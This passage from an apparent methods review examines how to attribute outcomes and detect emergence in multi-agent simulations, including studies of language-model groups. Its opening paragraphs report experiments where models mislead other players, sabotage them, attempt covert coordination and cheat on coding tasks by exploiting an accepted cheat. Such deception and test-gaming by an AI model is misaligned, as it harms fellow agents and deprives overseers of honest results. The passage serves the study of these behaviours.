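| Average | +10.9 | 4.2 to 18.1 |

The average increase is clear, but only exploitation and sabotage have intervals that exclude zero. The rules alone may not explain the increase, because 168 of the 177 scenarios built from existing games combined several kinds of change. For example, in one five-round game about contributing to a shared fund, the other players became more generous after the tested model made two large contributions. The model tried to mislead them by contributing in 8 of 12 games, up from 2 of 12. Fig also selects games and changes that seem likely to produce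 the behaviour, so the increase shows that a designer can elicit it but doesn't show how often it would occur elsewhere.

If a model sabotages others in one version of a game but not in another, its behaviour depends on the game, though another model might behave differently in the same game. When shown an accepted cheat, GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 96% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Replacing Luna with Claude would therefore remove all 96 percentage points of cheating, while hiding the cheat from Luna would remove 52. The two effects add up to 148 points because the cheating depends partly on the combination of the model and what it sees, just as the healer's contribution depends on the knight. A developer can prevent much of the cheating by changing either the model or what it sees. Vaid recommends labelling a program as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, which would help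 whatever model the team uses.

Whether an agent deserves blame also depends on what it knew. Chockler and Halpern give the example of ten marksmen who shoot a prisoner. They know that only one rifle has live bullets, but not which one. The marksman with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10, which is the responsibility each could expect before firing. The definition deliberately leaves out intentions, so it does not determine moral blame.

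Vaid's agents all had the rule against cheating in their instructions, so ignorance of the rule is unlikely to explain their cheating. The players in Fig's games also received the relevant rules, but human reviewers found that the players sometimes misunderstood them. In one game, Lantern Berths, a model mistook the number of players in a berth for a payoff and concluded that an ally had betrayed it. It then tried to recruit other players, so its attempts at covert coordination resulted partly from misunderstanding the game.

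## What counts as emergence

Researchers have defined emergence in several ways, and each definition requires different evidence. In the naming game, whole populations settle on a letter that their agents did not initially prefer, and it seems natural to call such a convention emergent.

### Outcomes that only a simulation can reveal

In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) calls a large-scale property of a system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules for the system's parts and its starting conditions, but only by simulating the system step by step. He contrasts this with strong emergence, in which the whole has causal powers that its parts cannot account for, and calls it "uncomfortably like magic".

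The main examples come from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are. A five-cell pattern called the glider reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal, so anyone can work out without running the game that it will be 1,000 cells away after 4,000 steps. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, grows irregularly and throws off gliders. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows forever is to run it. *Formalization of Weak Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (Szabo and Teo, 2015) reports that it settles down after 1,103 steps.

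Some critics object that this definition concerns only what people know, a dispute that *Strengthening Weak Emergence* discusses. Bedau answers that the definition depends on whether a shortcut exists, not whether anyone has found one. Even a being with unlimited computing speed would have to simulate the R pentomino.

Removing a component cannot test for weak emergence. An experimenter can refute a claim of weak emergence by finding a shortcut, but failing to find one does not prove the claim. In Lanchester's battle, the square law is a shortcut because it gives the number of survivors directly, so the outcome is not weakly emergent even though the units interact strongly. Bedau also believes that weak emergence is common in all complex systems. If so, the label would apply to most agent simulations, and knowing that it applied would teach us little about how their agents work together.

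### States that the parts cannot produce separately

A definition that Kubík proposed in 2003 is closer to ablation. It compares everything a group of agents can do together with everything they could do if their separate behaviours were simply overlaid. Szabo and Teo write this as

L(emergent) = L(whole) − L(sum),

where each L is a set of possible states of the system, and the minus sign removes from the first set every state that also belongs to the second.

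Suppose two delivery robots each drive straight to the same door when alone. When they work together, one has to stop in the corridor and wait. No overlay of their separate journeys includes a robot standing still in the corridor, so the queue is an emergent state, although the robots are only avoiding a collision. Szabo and Teo accept that the difference contains many such states, and treat it as a set of candidates from which an analyst can identify a property of interest, such as flocking.

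The sets can be enormous. If ten robots can each occupy any of 20 squares, there are about 10 trillion combinations. Szabo and Teo reduce the number by separating the possible states from the larger set of all combinations, and by measuring how much the agents interact. Their version also allows for different types of agent, agents that move, and agents that join or leave. They tested it on simulated flocks of birds.

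### What the whole predicts

In *Reconciling emergences* (2020), Rosas, Mediano and colleagues call a feature of the whole system causally emergent if it contains information about the future that no single part contains. *Greater than the parts* (2021), a review of this approach, describes emergent features as having "more predictive power than their constituent parts".

One of their examples works like a row of coins tossed repeatedly. The coins land at random, except that nine times out of ten, the number of heads stays even if it was even and odd if it was odd. Knowing whether the current number is even provides 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to be certain whether the next will be. Knowing how any single coin landed provides no information about whether the next number will be even.

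For larger systems, Rosas and colleagues propose a simpler test:

Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σ I(Xᵢ now; V later).

Here V is the feature of the whole, Xᵢ is the state of part i, and I is the mutual information, the number of bits one quantity provides about another. For the coins, Ψ is 0.53 − 0 = 0.53. *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (2026) points out that Ψ is known outside this theory as the redundancy-synergy index.

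According to the theory, a positive Ψ is enough to establish causal emergence, but a negative one is inconclusive because Ψ counts shared information more than once. If ten coins always show the same face and never change, that face provides 1 bit about the future. Each coin provides the same bit, so Ψ is 1 − 10 = −9. In a simulated flock of ten birds, Ψ was positive only when the birds had a moderate tendency to avoid one another. Without this tendency, they circled together, and each bird's position revealed much about where the flock's centre would be.

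The result also depends on how the analyst divides the system into parts. If the whole row of coins counts as one part, the whole predicts nothing that the part does not.

A positive Ψ does not show that the parts affect one another. Suppose someone tosses two coins and leaves them on a table. Whether the number of heads is even now perfectly predicts whether it will be even later, and this prediction carries 1 bit of information. Neither coin alone provides any information about whether the later number will be even, so Ψ is 1 bit even though the coins do not affect each other. To draw conclusions about interaction, a researcher has to compare the measured Ψ with its value for parts that do not affect one another.

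### Why a non-zero interaction term is not enough

The size of an interaction term depends on choices that have nothing to do with how the agents behave, so a nonzero term is not enough to call an outcome emergent without these definitions.

Suppose that a gate is open only while someone stands on each of two pressure plates. Two trained agents, A and B, each walk to their own plate and stay there, paying no attention to each other. The outcome is the share of the time that the gate is open, and the analyst can choose among three stand-ins for a removed agent:

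| Stand-in | Neither A nor B | Only A | Only B | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| An agent that is on the plate half the time, at random | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| An idle agent that starts on the plate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The interaction falls from 1 to 0 although A and B behave identically in every row.

It also depends on the scale. With random stand-ins, each trained agent doubles the time that the gate is open, whatever the other does. Independent effects that multiply in this way become additive after taking logarithms:

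log 1 − log 0.5 − log 0.5 + log 0.25 = 0.

Conversely, effects that add up exactly on one valid scale can interact on another. If two mines each add 10 gold to an income of 10, they have no interaction when income is measured in gold, but a negative one when it is measured on a log scale.

The healer adds something only when the knight is present, so their interaction stays positive on any scale that keeps the outcomes finite and in the same order. The interaction between A and B in the top row also stays positive on every such scale, even though they ignore each other, so this property is not evidence of coordination. Kubík would count the open gate as emergent because neither agent can produce it alone, but it can be predicted without a simulation.

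Shapley values cannot reveal a surplus either, because they add up to the same total however the agents produced the outcome. If a removed agent is replaced with nothing, A and B get 0.5 each, even though neither produces anything alone. Two apple pickers who each gather half the harvest, and would do so alone, also get 0.5 each. Similarly, the Shapley values that Tang and colleagues calculated for simulated market crashes would have added up to the total risk whether or not the crashes were emergent.

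### Removing rules from a simulated tumour

The component removed can also be a rule. In *Identifying Essential Rule Sets in Agent-Based Models Through Systematic Ablation*, Duong, Doan and colleagues (2026) removed the rules that govern a population of cells to find out which ones a tumour's spatial pattern depends on. The simulation starts with about 200 cancer cells in a cube of tissue, exposes them to a drug, and follows them for 30 days.

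The model has ten rules, and Duong and colleagues ran each version 50 times. They took 17 measurements, such as clustering, the mix of cell types and population size, at each of five times, which gave 85 numbers per run. They compared two versions by calculating a distance between their sets of runs, using these numbers.

Even two sets of runs of the same model differ, so the researchers randomly split the 50 runs of the full model into halves 100 times and measured the distance between the halves. The distance averaged 0.364, with a standard deviation of 0.038. They called a rule auxiliary if removing it produced a distance below 0.402 (one standard deviation above the average), and core if the distance was above 0.478 (three standard deviations above).

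| Rule removed | Distance from the full model | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Cells migrate | 32.89 | Core |
| Cells switch between drug-sensitive, tolerant and resistant types | 0.448 | Intermediate |
| Cells compete for nutrients | 0.387 | Auxiliary |
| Cells send chemical signals to each other | 0.378 | Auxiliary |
| Resistant cells protect their neighbours | 0.362 | Auxiliary |
| Immune cells attack the tumour | 0.349 | Auxiliary |
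| Crowding slows growth | 0.349 | Auxiliary |
| Competition, protection, immunity and crowding together | 0.367 | Auxiliary |

Migration clearly has an effect, but not only on the pattern. Without it, the population fell to between 10% and 20% of its normal size, so much of the distance may reflect how few cells survived.

Removing four rules together was valuable because it tested whether they compensate for one another, as the two healers do, and apparently the rules don't. Calibrating the thresholds against the model's own variation was also sensible, but each run used different settings for 15 parameters, so the baseline includes the effects of those differences as well as chance. Comparing pairs of runs with the same settings, one with a rule and one without it, might reveal smaller effects. The 95% intervals for all the auxiliary rules extend above the threshold for a core rule, but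 two of the intervals don't contain their own estimates, which suggests that the method for calculating the intervals exaggerates distances.

Duong and colleagues conclude that complex patterns emerge from three essential rules plus the diffusion of drugs and nutrients through the tissue. They tested only one of the three rules, migration. They kept the other two, nutrient-dependent growth and drug-induced death, because they considered them part of the model's definition. They also never ran a model with only the essential rules; their smallest version kept six of the ten. They describe six mechanisms as negligible, but these are five rules and one test that removed several rules together. One of the five, immune attack, could not have had an effect because immune cells made up 0% of the population.

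Removing diffusion raised the average final population from 1,184 cells to 27,591. Duong and colleagues excluded this version from the comparison, arguing that diffusion is a physical law and not a hypothesis about cells. The increase also depended on how diffusion was removed. Every cell had the same access to nutrients wherever it was, which removed the limit on growth. If the nutrients had stayed in place and run out locally, the tumour might have starved.

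The results provide some evidence against emergence, although the paper suggests the opposite. All the rules by which cells act directly on one another (signalling, crowding, protection and immune attack) were auxiliary. Cells still affect each other by using up nutrients, but much of the pattern may come from what each cell does by itself in a shared environment. Growing each cell's descendants separately, with the nutrient supply they had in the full simulation, and overlaying the results would test this.

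### Ten language models and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied the information-based approach to groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent guesses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses have to add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate or see each other's guesses, and after each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Ten agents that reason identically will make the same guess, so their total is always a multiple of ten and can jump back and forth over the target. To hit most targets, some agents have to behave differently from others.

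Riedl randomly assigned 200 groups to each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the middle of the remaining range each time. The second also gave each agent a persona, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

One measure was Ψ, with the group's error (its total minus the target) as the feature of the whole. Another used partial information decomposition, which divides what two agents' current guesses reveal about their next pair of guesses into four parts:

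total = unique to the first + unique to the second + redundant + synergistic.

Redundant information is available from either agent alone, while synergistic information is available only from both together. For example, if a quantity is 1 exactly when two coins show different faces, all the information the coins provide about it is synergistic.

Riedl shuffled the data to check whether the values could have arisen by chance. One shuffle swapped guesses among the agents within each round, which breaks up any individual roles. Another rearranged short blocks of rounds while keeping each round's guesses together. The second shuffle cannot rule out the problem of the two untouched coins, because it destroys the persistence of each agent's behaviour as well as any adjustment between agents. As a stricter control that addresses this problem, Riedl simulated agents that mechanically guess the middle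 of the range and measured only how the real agents departed from them.

The table compares the three prompts. In the last four rows, a small p-value is evidence that the measure was higher than the control would produce.

| Test | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Ψ, time trends removed | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 | p = 0.02 |
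| Pair synergy, finer data, time trends removed | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 | p = 0.991 |
| Pair synergy, finer data, mechanical agents as control | p = 0.999 | p = 0.896 | p = 0.025 |
| Three agents' guesses predict the group's next error | p = 0.974 | p = 0.846 | p < 0.001 |

In the rows with finer data, Riedl sorted the guesses into three categories instead of two. The evidence for synergy is inconsistent. Only groups told to think about others passed the test against mechanical agents, but they failed it when Riedl removed only time trends. Riedl attributes the failure to sparse data. The p-value of 0.025 is also modest support because only one of the three prompts passed.

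Individual groups provided even less evidence. On the main test of Ψ, only 3.5% were significant at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance. The combined result for all the groups was highly significant, which can happen when many groups show a small effect in the same direction. The combined result supports a claim about the groups on average but does not identify any one group as emergent.

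The result in the last row is much clearer. When the prompt told agents to think about others, any three of them typically helped predict the group's next error, which was not true under the other prompts. But three agents typically predicted no more than the best pair among them, so this was alignment more than synergy. Agents in these groups also differed from each other more consistently. Riedl assigned the prompts at random, so it is reasonable to conclude that the instruction changed how the groups behaved.

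Success rates in the game did not differ significantly among the three prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). Riedl limited that analysis to the first ten rounds because groups that fail play for longer and have more time to develop complex patterns. In further experiments, groups with only personas succeeded in 75% of games with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 71% with Qwen3. Groups that were also told to think about others succeeded in 71% of games with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 58% with Qwen3.

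Riedl's conclusion that prompts can turn a collection of agents into an integrated collective is therefore plausible as a description of how the agents align, but weaker as a claim that the group does something its members cannot do alone. Riedl also never removed or replaced an agent, so the experiment does not show whether a group depended on particular members.

### MACIE's synergy scores

Weinberg (2025), in *MACIE*, combines removal with a test for emergence in one tool. It replaces agents with ones that act at random, calculates leave-one-out effects and Shapley values, and then produces a Synergy Index:

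SI = [v(all) − Σ v(i)] / max[v(all), Σ v(i)],

where v(i) is the outcome when only agent i follows its own policy. The tool announces positive emergence if SI exceeds a chosen threshold.

An index of this kind should be zero when agents do not interact, but SI is zero in that case only if a team of random agents also scores zero. In GridWorld, one of Weinberg's four test environments, two agents cross a small grid and score 7.69 on average. Replacing the first lowers the score to 2.82, and replacing the second lowers it to 2.36. Weinberg gives the total effect of both agents as 10.20, so two random agents would score about −2.51. The interaction is

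7.69 − 2.82 − 2.36 + (−2.51) = 0.

The formula for SI nevertheless gives (7.69 − 2.36 − 2.82) / 7.69 = 0.33. The published value is −0.099, which Weinberg explains by suggesting that the agents sometimes blocked each other's paths. The paper's removal figures support neither number as a measure of interaction.

Negative scores also make SI hard to interpret. In CoopNav, three agents try to spread out over three landmarks and lose points for collisions. They averaged −73.4, and their attribution scores imply that random agents would have averaged about −47. Yet this team received the highest SI in the study, 0.461, and Weinberg says it coordinated successfully. If the agents had the same attribution scores but did not interact at all, the printed formula would give −1.28. Dividing by the larger absolute value, which the program may do, would give 0.56, because Σ v(i) includes the random agents'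 penalties three times and v(all) does not. The team's 0.461 is therefore not evidence of emergence, since agents that do not interact could score higher.

In the third environment, two predators averaged exactly 0, while the individual scores had a positive sum. This makes SI −1, whatever the size of that sum. Weinberg interprets the −1 as severe interference between the predators.

MACIE also scores pairs of agents by taking the effect of replacing both and subtracting the two leave-one-out effects. This reverses the sign of the usual interaction term. When the analyst removes the agents at the pressure plates without replacing them, the pair's score is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which would count as interference or redundancy under MACIE, although the gate cannot open without both agents. Using Shapley values instead would not help, because in a team of two they always add up to the effect of replacing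 both, so the score would always be zero.

It is easy to correct the index by measuring everything relative to the team of random agents:

[v(all) − v(none)] − Σ [v(i) − v(none)].

This equals the sum of all the interaction terms for groups of two or more, which is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 for the knight, archer and healer. But the corrected index would still be 0.25 for the two agents at the plates with random stand-ins, so it cannot distinguish emergence from ordinary interaction.

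To test whether agents respond to each other, an analyst could replace each one with a recording of its own moves from another game with the same starting position. If two agents keep a gate open without reacting to each other, the gate would stay open just as long with recordings. A team whose members adjust to one another should do worse, because recorded moves can't adjust to the current game.
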